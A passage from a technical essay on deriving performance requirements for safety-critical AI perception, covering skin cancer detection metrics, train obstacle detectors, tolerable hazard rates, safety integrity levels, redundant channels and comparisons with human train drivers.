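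It often helps to run the formula over the whole range of ratios that doctors and patients would defend. If one detector is better at every ratio in that range, the disagreement about the exact ratio doesn't affect the choice. If the order reverses within the range, someone with the authority to make the value judgement has to decide and record the reasons.

### Why one number is not enough for approval

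Expected cost is useful for choosing between models or thresholds, but it is a poor acceptance criterion because fewer errors of one type can offset more of another. At a ratio of 15 to 1, for example, ten more missed melanomas and 150 fewer false alarms would leave the total unchanged. Setting a separate limit for each type of error prevents this.

Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* lists separate sensitivity targets for the company's DERM system, 95% for melanoma and for squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, presumably because basal cell carcinoma is the least dangerous. The company reports sensitivities of 97%, 98% and 98% respectively for the two years to November 2025. It also reports 98% for all skin cancers together, but only 1,889 of the 9,742 cancers were melanomas, so that figure is a poor measure of melanoma sensitivity. If melanoma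 sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, well below the target, the combined figure would drop by just 1.4 percentage points.

NICE also considered missed cancers and false alarms separately. In one study, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person, but its specificity was 45.0%, compared with 77.4%. With separate figures rather than an average, the committee could conclude that nothing suggested DERM missed more cancers and still ask for better evidence on whether it would save dermatologists any work.

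### Matching boxes to people

Before testers can count an object detector's hits and misses, they need a rule for matching the boxes it draws to the objects in the image. An image from a train's camera may show six people, for example, while the detector draws five boxes. Classifying a skin photograph doesn't require such a rule, because each photograph gets one answer, which is right or wrong. The draft computer vision standard from CEN and CENELEC therefore stresses that testers must set out the matching process before they calculate F1 for a detector.

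A detection usually counts as correct if its box and the reference box overlap by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. SMIRK's developers applied this rule. Suppose the reference box around a distant person is 8 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size 3 pixels further to the left. The boxes share a strip 5 pixels wide out of a total of 11, an overlap of 0.45. This counts as one miss and one false alarm with a limit of 0.5 but as a hit with a limit of 0.4, even though the train would brake either way.

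The rule must also cover groups and duplicates. If each box can match only one person, a single large box around three people standing together counts as one hit and two misses at best, although it would stop the train just as well as three boxes. Two testers with different rules can calculate different miss rates from the same output, so the requirement should state the rule.

### Where the missed person is

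Even with a good matching rule, a plain miss rate weights every person equally. Suppose ten people are in view, nine on a platform and one on the track. A detector that misses only one person has a sensitivity of 90%, whether that person is on the track or at the far end of the platform.

Separate miss rates solve this more transparently than weights. A tester can report one for people in the train's path, another for people close enough to step into it, and a third for everyone else. The third still matters somewhat, because a detector that misses a distant bystander in a dark coat may also miss a person in a dark coat on the track. For cars, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) similarly uses detailed labels of street scenes to sort detection errors into categories by fixed rules, and proposes a filtered miss rate.

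Alternatively, people could look at the output and judge it. *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025), from TU Dresden, tested how people form such judgements. In each of three experiments, 33 laypeople watched 48 sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people whom an AI system had supposedly detected, but the researchers had placed the highlights by hand to control every error. Participants learned from a video that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. They then rated its performance from 0 to 100, for each image and for the whole sequence, and explained their ratings in writing.

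| Highlights in the sequence | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| All people marked | 95 |
| Object also marked as a person | 79 |
| Hard-to-see person missed | 66 |
| Clearly visible person missed | 54 |
| Hard-to-see person missed, in the train's path and less than 40 m away | 36 |
| Hard-to-see person missed, outside its path and more than 80 m away | 82 |

Position had the largest effect despite the instructions, and this held in all three experiments. The participants were apparently rating collision avoidance rather than detection. Their judgment about harm was sound, but an auditor who works this way produces a score that mixes the detector's performance with the danger of the scenes that happened to be in the test.

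Other results cast further doubt on ratings by eye. In the first experiment, missing someone in three of the ten images earned about the same rating as missing them in all ten (56 and 58), although that difference could decide whether a train brakes. Ratings also depended on whether people judged whole sequences or single images. When a clearly visible person was missed, the whole sequence received 54 points, but its individual images averaged 69. Trained auditors might do better than laypeople, and the 48 sequences did not fully separate the influences on ratings. For example, large groups were often also in danger. Still, it seems safer to write the importance of position into the metric, where it applies equally to every detector.

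### Groups and individuals

An error that is rare overall can also be common for some people. According to NICE, DERM missed no cancers in Skin Analytics' recent data on people with black or brown skin, but Black and Asian patients account for less than 0.5% of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses. If 0.5% of the 1,889 melanomas in the company's figures came from these groups, there would be about nine, and detecting all nine would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%. NICE therefore asked for a health professional to review every case in people with black or brown skin until more data are available.

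Cases can be divided by more than skin colour. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add age, sex, the camera used and how difficult a case is, and warn that acceptable results for women and for Black patients can hide poor results for Black women. Each further division makes the groups smaller, so a provider cannot report every combination with useful precision. It has to choose those where it has reason to expect a difference, such as those involving a camera that was rare in the training data.

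Results for a group are still averages. Two models with the same accuracy can err on different people, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. A provider trains many models with varied data and settings, keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best, and compares their predictions for the same person. The conflict ratio is the share of models that give the less common prediction. If 60 of 100 models predict "melanoma" and 40 predict "benign", the ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5.

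In a well-known dataset on reoffending, more than two million comparably accurate models gave conflicting predictions for 52% of the people. A sample of only 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48%. These figures sound worse than they are, because a person counts even if only one model's prediction differs from the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also define a stricter measure, the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen limit.

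They connect this to the AI Act's documentation duties, which mention accuracy for "specific persons". In their proposal, the provider gives the deployer a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new case, and the deployer has a human review cases with a high ratio. They acknowledge that the Act does not require deployers to do this review. "Specific persons" may not mean individuals, since a provider cannot know in advance whom a hospital will examine, but the tool could be useful under either reading. It would not catch errors that all the models share. If every model learned from photographs of light skin, all of them might miss the same melanoma on dark skin, and the conflict ratio would be zero. The main experiments used simple decision trees and tables of personal data, so it is still unclear how well the method works for images.

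### Signs of a badly chosen metric

Some faults in a metric show up before the real test, with a few minutes of arithmetic:

- A system that always gives the same answer scores well. Testers should calculate the metric for "always yes" and "always no" first.
- The metric hardly reacts to serious harm. If a test contains 2,000 people, most of them on platforms, then changing five hits on people in the train's path into misses raises the overall miss rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.
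- The metric changes although the harm does not, for instance when a tester lowers the overlap limit for boxes from 0.5 to 0.4.
- The score rises when the component refuses difficult cases, because refused cases drop out of the calculation.
- Nobody can translate a change in the score into consequences. A hospital can discuss three more missed melanomas a year, but it has no way of knowing whether to worry about a fall in F1 from 0.28 to 0.27.

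## Deriving the required level from the harm that can be tolerated

A metric such as misses per encounter still needs a limit, which safety engineers usually derive from the top down. They name a hazard, set the highest rate at which it may occur, subtract what other causes will contribute, allow for what other safeguards prevent, and give the remainder to the AI component. Anyone can check the calculation, but some of its inputs are rough estimates, and the highest tolerable rate is a value judgement.

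### A worked example

This example returns to the driverless train, with invented numbers. The hazard is a serious collision, in which the train kills or badly injures a person on the track. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate of a dangerous event that a safety assessment accepts. Here it is one serious collision in 10 million hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would have one serious collision every two years on average.

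Suppose a train encounters a person in its path once in 1,000 hours. If the detector misses the person, the chance of serious harm is 1 in 10, because most people step aside in time. The rest is a division:

allowed miss rate = tolerable hazard rate ÷ (encounters per hour × chance that a miss causes serious harm)

= 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻³ × 10⁻¹) = 10⁻³

The detector may miss 1 in 1,000 encounters, which would take about 3,000 test encounters without a miss to demonstrate.

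This calculation assigns the whole tolerable rate to the detector. Brakes can fail too, and if engineers reserve half the rate for such causes, the detector may miss only 1 person in 2,000. But if a separate safeguard stopped the train in nine out of ten cases where the detector missed someone, a miss rate of 1 in 100 would be enough.

A safeguard can lower the safety level required of a component only for the hazards that the safeguard prevents. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) accounts for existing safeguards before it sets safety levels for automated train functions. One such safeguard is automatic train protection, an independent system that keeps a train from speeding. It lowers the level required of the software that controls the speed, but not the level required for detecting people on the track, because it doesn't protect a person whom the camera has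 missed.

The allowed miss rate is very sensitive to the encounter rate. With the two encounters a day that Gleirscher and colleagues assumed for freight trains, it falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 83,000. The same detector could therefore be good enough for a fenced line but far too weak for one that people regularly cross. The detector's developer has no control over the encounter rate and often has no data on it.

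The tolerable hazard rate itself has to be chosen, because no formula gives it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, refers to several established principles for choosing it. Under ALARP, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. These principles can lead to different rates for the same train, so someone has to choose between them and take responsibility for the choice.

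### Safety integrity levels

Engineers often work with grades instead of individual rates. IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of dangerous failure rates:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
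| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, such as an encounter with a person. The per-demand column is for functions that have to act at most once a year, and the per-hour column is for all others. The choice of column can change the SIL. For example, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 encounters is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 per demand. If it has one encounter every 1,000 hours, it misses one per million hours, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the per-hour column.

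A higher SIL also requires stricter development methods, so a component cannot achieve its SIL through a low failure rate alone. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) points out that engineers determine the required level from the consequences of a failure and treat the control system as a black box. At that stage, it makes no difference whether the system contains a neural network or a relay.

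The difference is in how engineers divide up the permitted failures. For a SIL 1 function that may fail in 10% of demands, Braband and Schäbe suggest allowing 5% for hardware and 5% for the AI algorithm. Even in their deliberately simple example, which sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement, they reserve half of the algorithm's share for the chance that the training sample was misleading. The other half covers the error probability calculated from that sample.

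### From encounters to images

Developers who train a model on single images need to convert the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters into a limit per image. Suppose the camera takes ten usable images during each approach, and the train brakes if the detector finds the person in any of them. If misses are independent, a miss rate of *p* per image gives a miss rate of *p*¹⁰ per encounter. Since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001, the detector can miss the person in about half of all images and still meet the limit. If misses are fully correlated, a person missed in one image is missed in all ten, so the limit per image is 0.1%.

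Real detectors lie between these extremes. A dark coat stays dark for the whole approach, but the person also grows larger in the image, turns, or walks out of a shadow. The following limits come from a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), in which some encounters are harder than others and misses are independent within each encounter:

| Correlation between misses in the same encounter | Allowed miss rate per image |
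|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 0.1% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of ten images. The benefit of better images is also limited. If the detector cannot detect 2 in 1,000 people at any point in the approach, it fails the requirement even if it finds everyone else in every image.

To measure the correlation, testers need recordings of complete approaches rather than single images. They can then compare the overall miss rate with the miss rate on images that come right after a miss. If the detector misses 25% of all images but 80% of those that come right after a miss, the correlation between neighbouring images is (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

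A more direct check is to count the approaches in which the detector never found the person. If misses were independent and the miss rate were 25% per image, this would happen about once in a million approaches, so a single case among 1,000 is strong evidence against independence. The count is also a safer basis for approval than the correlation, because two detectors with the same correlation can differ in how many people they miss completely. The correlation is more useful during development, when there are too few recordings to expect a complete miss.

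### From a safety objective to a neural network's sensitivity

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the top-down method to an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they approach a restricted area. It can also brake by itself, but the analysis excludes this. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failed warning counts as "minor" in aviation terms and may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours.

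1. An earlier safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to signs that the AI component misses. Pai halves this, because a flight involves two such signs on average, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.
2. The system has to detect a sign from up to 85 m away. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking distance use up about 66 m, so little more than a second remains for detection. The design uses twelve images.
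3. Software after the network confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of the twelve images. Seven misses therefore mean a missed sign.
4. If misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The chance of seven or more reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the network misses 12.4% of images.
5. Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin. On test images, the network must have a sensitivity of at least 90%.

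At exactly 10%, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000 cases, a quarter of the tolerable rate. The derivation sets no limit on false alarms, which Pai leaves to later work.

Its weak point is the assumption of independence. Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are correlated, but argues that the assumption can still be used to define the requirements, though not to verify them. The paper maintains that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", but this is true only if misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.1 in the statistical model from the last table, a network with 90% sensitivity would miss about 0.8% of signs, forty times the objective. If the 10% of images it missed were every image of the signs with faded paint, it would miss one sign in ten.

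Pai requires testers to check every requirement, including the limit of one missed sign in 5,000, with realistic, correlated data. A network that has trouble with faded paint would fail that test. The 90% is therefore a reasonable development target, but approval has to depend on the limit per sign.

### Railway targets that differ

Railway researchers have derived objectives for machine-learned perception in several projects, with partly conflicting results. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, start from three goals: the system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train needs, recognise people in that space or close enough for the train's suction to endanger them, and avoid unjustified emergency braking. One analysis they cite derived objectives ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3.

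safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, settled on a failure probability of 1% per demand. The project chose a per-demand target because regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. It treats the figure as 1 minus sensitivity, so the system has to find 99% of obstacles across a set of labelled test scenarios. Its overall aim was to be as good as a driver, which may not be very demanding, given how few collisions drivers can avoid.

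In the worked example, a detector that met the 1% target would cause one serious collision in a million hours, ten times the tolerable rate. At the encounter rate Gleirscher and colleagues assume, it would miss an obstacle about once in 1,200 hours. Their tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is the upper limit of SIL 3, and they conclude from the available performance data that a single machine-learned channel cannot achieve that rate.

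The two targets may both be right despite these figures, because a regional train on a quiet line and a freight train with two encounters a day need different detectors, and the two projects also started from different ideas of what is tolerable. But a supplier who reads only "1%" or "SIL 3" in a specification cannot tell which assumptions produced it. The specification should therefore give the encounter rate, the chance of harm and the safeguards already counted alongside the target.

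ISO/PAS 8800, a technical document on AI safety in cars, leaves it to other standards to derive the required accuracy from the harm that can be tolerated. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but no such breakdown exists for cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to the driver.

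### Whether a learned model can have a failure rate

The concept of a failure rate comes from hardware engineering. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate how many out of a million will fail in an hour. Software does not wear out, and its errors are "systematic", which in functional safety means that they have a definite cause and disappear only when someone changes the design or another relevant factor. Pai explains that aviation guidelines therefore deliberately set no failure probabilities for software and instead require stricter development for more dangerous functions.

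Like software, a trained model repeats its errors. If it misses a person in one image, it will miss that person in every identical image until someone retrains it. Critics can reasonably object that such an error is a defect to repair, and that a budget for random failures only lets the manufacturer leave it in.

Braband and Schäbe nevertheless want to give AI a share of that budget, because a learned model is essentially a statistical fit to data and will be wrong for some inputs. Pai makes this precise by defining the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the model errs. The randomness comes from which image the model receives next, since the model itself is fixed.

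Suppose a detector misses everyone in a dark coat at dusk and nobody else. If they make up 1 in 1,000 of the people it encounters, its miss rate is 0.1% and it meets the requirement. Near a warehouse whose staff walk home at dusk in dark coats, they might make up 1 in 20, and the same detector's miss rate would be 5%. A relay's failure rate also varies with heat and humidity, but rarely by a factor of 50 from one station to the next. A learned model's failure rate is therefore meaningful only for stated operating conditions, including how often each kind of case occurs.

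TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), takes a cautious middle position. It accepts statistical evaluation of strictly deterministic models, but describes extending random-failure assumptions to AI as a "relatively novel approach". Testers can obtain a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper bound, and good metrics alone are generally not sufficient evidence of safety.

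The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, so a manufacturer who wants to use one in a safety function must first argue that the model is not in Class III.

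Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises the report for describing an AI system, in wording that Ladkin quotes, as a model that stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it. This description does not fit adaptive control, such as that in NASA's experimental MD-11 airliner, where a neural network translated the pilots' commands into engine thrust and kept learning in flight. The published text instead describes AI as a model that computes outputs from learned parameters, which removes part of the objection. Ladkin still seems right that the report does not adequately cover adaptive control, because the report's classification allows AI in a safety function only if the learning ends before use.

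In discussing failure rates, Ladkin notes that statistical methods for evaluating safety-related software are controversial, but does not reject them. For an adaptive controller, Ladkin asks for accuracy on all inputs within its operating range. No camera-based detector could meet that requirement, so applying it to perception would effectively ban such detectors.

ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440 as the successor to TR 5469. According to DIN's project entry, TR 5469 is purely informative, whereas Part 1 of the new series will contain requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, states that the scope has not changed and still includes conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The comment period for a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application,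 closed on 11 April 2026.

The case for using failure rates is stronger, mainly because without them nobody can say whether a detector with known imperfections is good enough for a given train. But the critics are right about identified defects. Once testers know that the detector misses people in dark coats at dusk, the developer should try to fix this even if the average failure rate is within the limit, and the requirement should include a separate limit for such cases.

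### What a second sensor buys

Two detectors together may achieve a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 even if neither can alone. Gleirscher and colleagues propose two independent channels and a voter that decides "to the safe side": it reports an obstacle if either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if they disagree. A miss is then dangerous only if both channels miss the same obstacle. If their misses are fully independent, each detector may miss 3.2% of encounters, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. False alarms nearly double, because either channel can stop the train.

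Shared causes of failure reduce the gain quickly. Fog can blind two cameras at once, and two networks trained on the same photographs may both have learned too little about people lying down. If *m* is the miss rate of each detector and *s* the share of its misses that come from a shared cause, then approximately:

double misses = *s* × *m* + ((1 − *s*) × *m*)²

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Allowed miss rate for each detector |
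|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

At 10%, a second sensor still allows each detector to be about nine times worse than a detector used alone would have to be. At 50%, the factor is two, which may not justify the cost and the extra false alarms.

To reduce shared causes of failure, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and types of sensor. Gleirscher and colleagues would also accept two differently trained neural networks. This is probably a weaker form of diversity, at least if both networks receive images from the same camera. TR 5469 reports that images manipulated to fool one network generally also fool networks with other designs, so different networks can share unintended weaknesses.

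Testers therefore need separate evidence that the channels are independent. They should run both channels on the same encounters and count the ones that both miss. If each channel misses 30 of 1,000 encounters, independent channels would both miss about one, and ten would be a clear sign of a shared cause. TR 5469 also mentions simulation as a way to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common failures. Simulation is useful for finding such failures but much less convincing as proof of their absence, because it includes only the fog, coats and postures that its developers thought of.

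### What a simpler monitor buys

Instead of a second detector, engineers can add a simple conventional system that checks the AI component's decisions and blocks dangerous ones. Braband and Schäbe see this as one of only two ways to avoid an extensive safety assessment of the AI itself. The other is to use the AI where its errors cannot hurt anyone. The monitor must then meet the full safety integrity level, but engineers know how to build and assess such simple systems.

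This works well when a simple rule can recognise a dangerous output. For example, a robot arm can have a conventional speed limit that applies regardless of what its neural network commands. But TR 5469 points out that if the limits are too restrictive, the component ends up behaving like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using AI.

A simple rule is harder to find for perception. The train needs a neural network because a few lines of code cannot reliably tell a person from a bush. A radar that stops the train for any large object between the rails could catch some of the camera's misses, but it could also stop the train for an empty cardboard box. A monitor that only checks whether the detector's bounding boxes are plausible cannot notice a person for whom the detector has drawn no box.

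Some monitors check the input instead and raise an alarm when an image differs too much from the training data or when the train has left its approved operating conditions. These monitors often use machine learning too. The National Academies caution that they also make errors, and that a network may fail to recognize a new kind of object as new if it differs from familiar ones only in ways that never varied in the training data. Engineers should measure how many of the detector's misses such a monitor catches before they count it as a safeguard. If it catches half, the allowed miss rate in the worked example rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. If it misses the same people as the detector, the limit stays at 1 in 1,000.

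## Setting the required level by comparison with people

The calculation for the train's detector needed an encounter rate, a chance of harm and a decision about how many collisions are tolerable, but a comparison with the driver needs none of these. A driverless train meets the same people on the track as a train with a driver on the same line, so if it detects them at least as often and as early, it should hit no more of them.

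The new unknown is the driver's performance, which depends on who is driving, what state they are in and what task they are doing. The choice of driver, state and task for the comparison can change the required level by a factor of several.

### Choosing the person

Suppose ten drivers each encounter 1,000 people on the track. Nine of them fail to see 10 people each, a miss rate of 1%, and the tenth fails to see 110. Together they miss 200 of 10,000, so their average miss rate is 2%. A detector with a miss rate of 1.5% is safer than this average but more dangerous than nine of the ten drivers.

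A railway could exclude the tenth driver because exhausted people should not be driving trains. The reference would then be 1%, and the detector would fail. A small test cannot reliably identify the best driver, so it cannot support a stricter reference based on that person. If ten equally good drivers each miss 1% of people and are each tested on 100 encounters, at least one will almost certainly miss nobody by luck.

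The required level also depends on the driver's state. A driver who has just started a shift and knows that researchers are watching sets a stricter reference than the same driver six hours later. The driver's typical state is the fairer basis for predicting what will change on the railway, although the alert state is closer to what the railway expects of its staff.

People working with aids can set a much higher reference level than people working alone. Suppose the average driver misses 2% of people, the detector misses 1.5%, and their misses are independent. If the railway installs the detector as an assistant in the cab, driver and detector together miss only 0.03%. A driverless train with the same detector would miss fewer people than the unaided driver, but 50 times as many as the driver and detector together. In practice the gap would be smaller, because their misses would partly coincide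 and the driver might come to rely on the assistant. A railway that could afford the combination should still compare the driverless train with it, not only with the unaided driver.

Drivers also look for things other than people. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) lists rails buckled by heat, damaged overhead lines, broken crossing gates and loads slipping off passing trains among the things that may require emergency braking. A detector that finds people better than any driver covers none of these, so unless the train has other equipment to detect them, the comparison does not hold for the driver's whole job.

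A requirement to match human performance can apply to each metric separately or only to overall harm. In the NICE assessment, the skin cancer system DERM found slightly more cancers than dermatologists but raised many more false alarms, so it would fail a requirement to match them on each metric but might pass one based on overall harm. Matching on each metric is easier to check, although overall harm is closer to what people care about. Measuring overall harm has the same weaknesses as any total that weights errors by their harm.

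### The driver as a "reference system"

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) makes the comparison a legal option for railways. The organisation that proposes a change to the railway chooses among the three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one. Codes of practice are of little help so far, because there are no concrete standards for AI-based perception, as Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025), in *Safe.trAIn*, point out. That leaves an explicit risk estimate or a comparison with a reference system, which has to meet four conditions:

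- It has proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It works under similar operational conditions.
- It works under similar environmental conditions.

Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre of the German Federal Railway Authority but do not speak for it, conclude that a driver can serve as the reference. It is not obvious that a person can be a "system", because the regulation's definition of a technical system excludes human operators. But its general definition of a system covers any part of the railway that undergoes a change, and a system's description must include human elements where they are relevant.

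They argue that the comparison can be made one function at a time, for example detecting an object and then deciding whether it is an obstacle, because the regulation requires only similarity. They treat an ordinary colour camera as similar to the eye, but not a radar or laser scanner. A train that relies on one of those needs further evidence that it is at least as safe, either from another reference system or from one of the other two methods.

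If the comparison succeeds, the risk counts as acceptable without an explicit estimate. The safety requirements may come from safety analyses of the reference system or from its safety records. Researchers have tried both approaches for train drivers, using simulator experiments and accident statistics.

### 711 reactions to a cube

In *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*, Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) tested 43 qualified train drivers, 18 in a simulator at TU Berlin and 25 in one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The public dataset that Tagiew and Balaji describe contains 711 of the drivers' reactions.

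A cube appeared on or beside a straight track about 800 m ahead while the drivers were travelling at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. It was 90 or 180 cm high and either orange, like a German railway safety jacket, or a duller brown. The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw it. They knew they would not hit it and did not have to brake.

In *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025) report mean reaction times ranging from 1.2 seconds for a large orange cube at 160 km/h to 13.7 seconds for a small brown one at 40 km/h. These are geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very slow reactions than ordinary averages are. The cube's size and contrast and the train's speed clearly affected reaction times, but the results for different train protection systems were inconclusive.

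The effect of speed looks odd at first, because drivers reacted faster on faster trains. Converting the times for the small brown cube into distances explains most of it:

| Speed | Mean reaction time | Distance covered by then | Distance left to the cube | Distance needed to stop at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 13.7 s | 152 m | about 650 m | 62 m |
| 100 km/h | 5.9 s | 163 m | about 640 m | 386 m |
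| 160 km/h | 3.2 s | 140 m | about 660 m | 988 m |

At every speed, the train covered roughly 150 m before the horn sounded. The cube probably has to reach a certain size in the driver's view, which happens sooner on a faster train. Cogan and Milius also suggest in *Train Driver Visual Performance* that drivers concentrate more on the track ahead at higher speeds. It is therefore safer to set the required level as a distance than as a time. A limit of 13.7 seconds, taken from the slow runs, would let a train at 160 km/h cover 600 m before it reacted.

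Reaction times vary widely around these means. In the Berlin simulator, drivers at 100 km/h with signals displayed in the cab took 6.7 seconds on average to react to a small brown cube, with a geometric standard deviation of 3.2. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which fits reaction times fairly well, about one reaction in six takes longer than 22 seconds. By then the train is less than 200 m from the cube, half the distance it needs to stop. This estimate is based on only 16 measurements, but it shows how much the required level depends on whether the machine has to match only the average reaction or also the slow ones. Some reactions were slow because the driver was looking at the console when the cube appeared, as video recordings showed in six of the slowest cases at DLR.

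The biggest gap in the data is the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, which is in neither the project report nor the cleaned dataset. Without that number, the data give no human miss rate to replace the 1 in 1,000 in the sample requirement. They also give no false alarm rate. The researchers discarded horn signals when no cube was in view, because drivers also use the horn in normal operation.

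Several features of the experiment probably made the drivers perform better than they do at work. They expected cubes, each run lasted at most about half an hour, and they did not have to decide whether an object was dangerous. But they did not know the route, and the lack of real danger may have made them less attentive.

The simulators also differed. Reaction times in Berlin were 67% to 78% longer than at DLR under comparable conditions. A real 90 cm cube at 800 m spans about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). It spanned 3.8 arcminutes on the Berlin screen but 6.7 at DLR, as much as a real cube more than 1.5 m high at the same distance. The DLR drivers therefore had an easier task, and a railway that based its requirement on their results would demand better performance from a machine than drivers can achieve on a real track.

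Milius and colleagues turned the results into a tool that predicts reaction times for other speeds and sizes, but they advise against using it as a general basis for technical requirements. That seems right, because the results differ greatly from those on real tracks. In the German field tests that Tagiew and Balaji list, the median distance at which drivers detected a person was 240 m by day, 400 m if the person wore a safety jacket, and less than 60 m at night. A detector that finds people at 300 m would exceed the 240 m daytime median but fall far short of the simulator result for a small brown cube.

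### What accident records suggest

Accident records come from real driving, but they include only the obstacles that trains hit. Most of the trees that drivers stopped in front of go unrecorded. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) deals with this gap by making a bold assumption that drivers never see an obstacle in time to stop at night and in curves. If so, every obstacle in those conditions leads to an accident, and the accident rate equals the obstacle rate.

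They then compare this rate with the one on straight track in daylight:

1. Straight track in daylight accounts for 41.55% of train traffic. If drivers avoided nothing there either, and obstacles were equally common everywhere, it would also account for 41.55% of accidents.
2. In fact it accounts for 33.72% of the 611 usable accidents, which come from one European region.
3. Relative to traffic, accidents are therefore 28.43% rarer there than at night or in curves. The paper credits drivers with the whole difference.
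4. Since drivers avoid no collisions in the other conditions by assumption, they avoid 28.43% × 41.55% = 11.81% overall.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that obstacles are equally common everywhere. If they were 20% more common at night and in curves, the same accidents would mean that drivers avoid only 14% of collisions in good visibility. If they were 40% more common, drivers would avoid almost none. Such differences are plausible because wild animals, many of which are most active at dusk or at night, are one of the three most frequent categories in the data.

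The estimate could also be too low. The paper treats a bend with a radius of almost 10 km as a curve, although a driver can often see quite far along such a gentle bend. Slow trains can stop within a short distance, even at night. Any collisions that drivers avoid in these conditions make the true figure higher than the estimate. The published confidence interval does not account for any of these uncertainties.

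Four of the six authors work for Futurail, which develops driverless train technology and would benefit from a low reference. This is a reason to repeat the analysis with another operator's data, preferably excluding animals, but not a reason to dismiss it. Its general finding agrees with the field tests, in which drivers often detected people too late for a fast train to stop.

The choice of method can also change the required level by orders of magnitude. For an equipment failure that could directly kill someone, the European Commission requires no further reduction once the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour or lower. In the data that Lahneche and colleagues use, each train hits a person on the track once every one or two years. At the 7.5 hours of running per day that they assume, this is about 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a thousand times the Commission's rate. The two rates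 measure different things, because many of these collisions were unpreventable and some were probably suicides. But a company that is allowed to choose between an explicit estimate and a comparison with drivers has an incentive to choose the comparison.

### When the train cannot stop anyway

The figure of 12% depends as much on the train's braking distance as on how far the driver can see. According to Tagiew, a train needs 652 m to stop from 130 km/h, and trains have about five times the braking distance of road vehicles. If the driver sees a person at 240 m and brakes instantly, the train stops in time only from speeds below about 79 km/h. At night, when the driver sees the person at 60 m, the limit is about 39 km/h.

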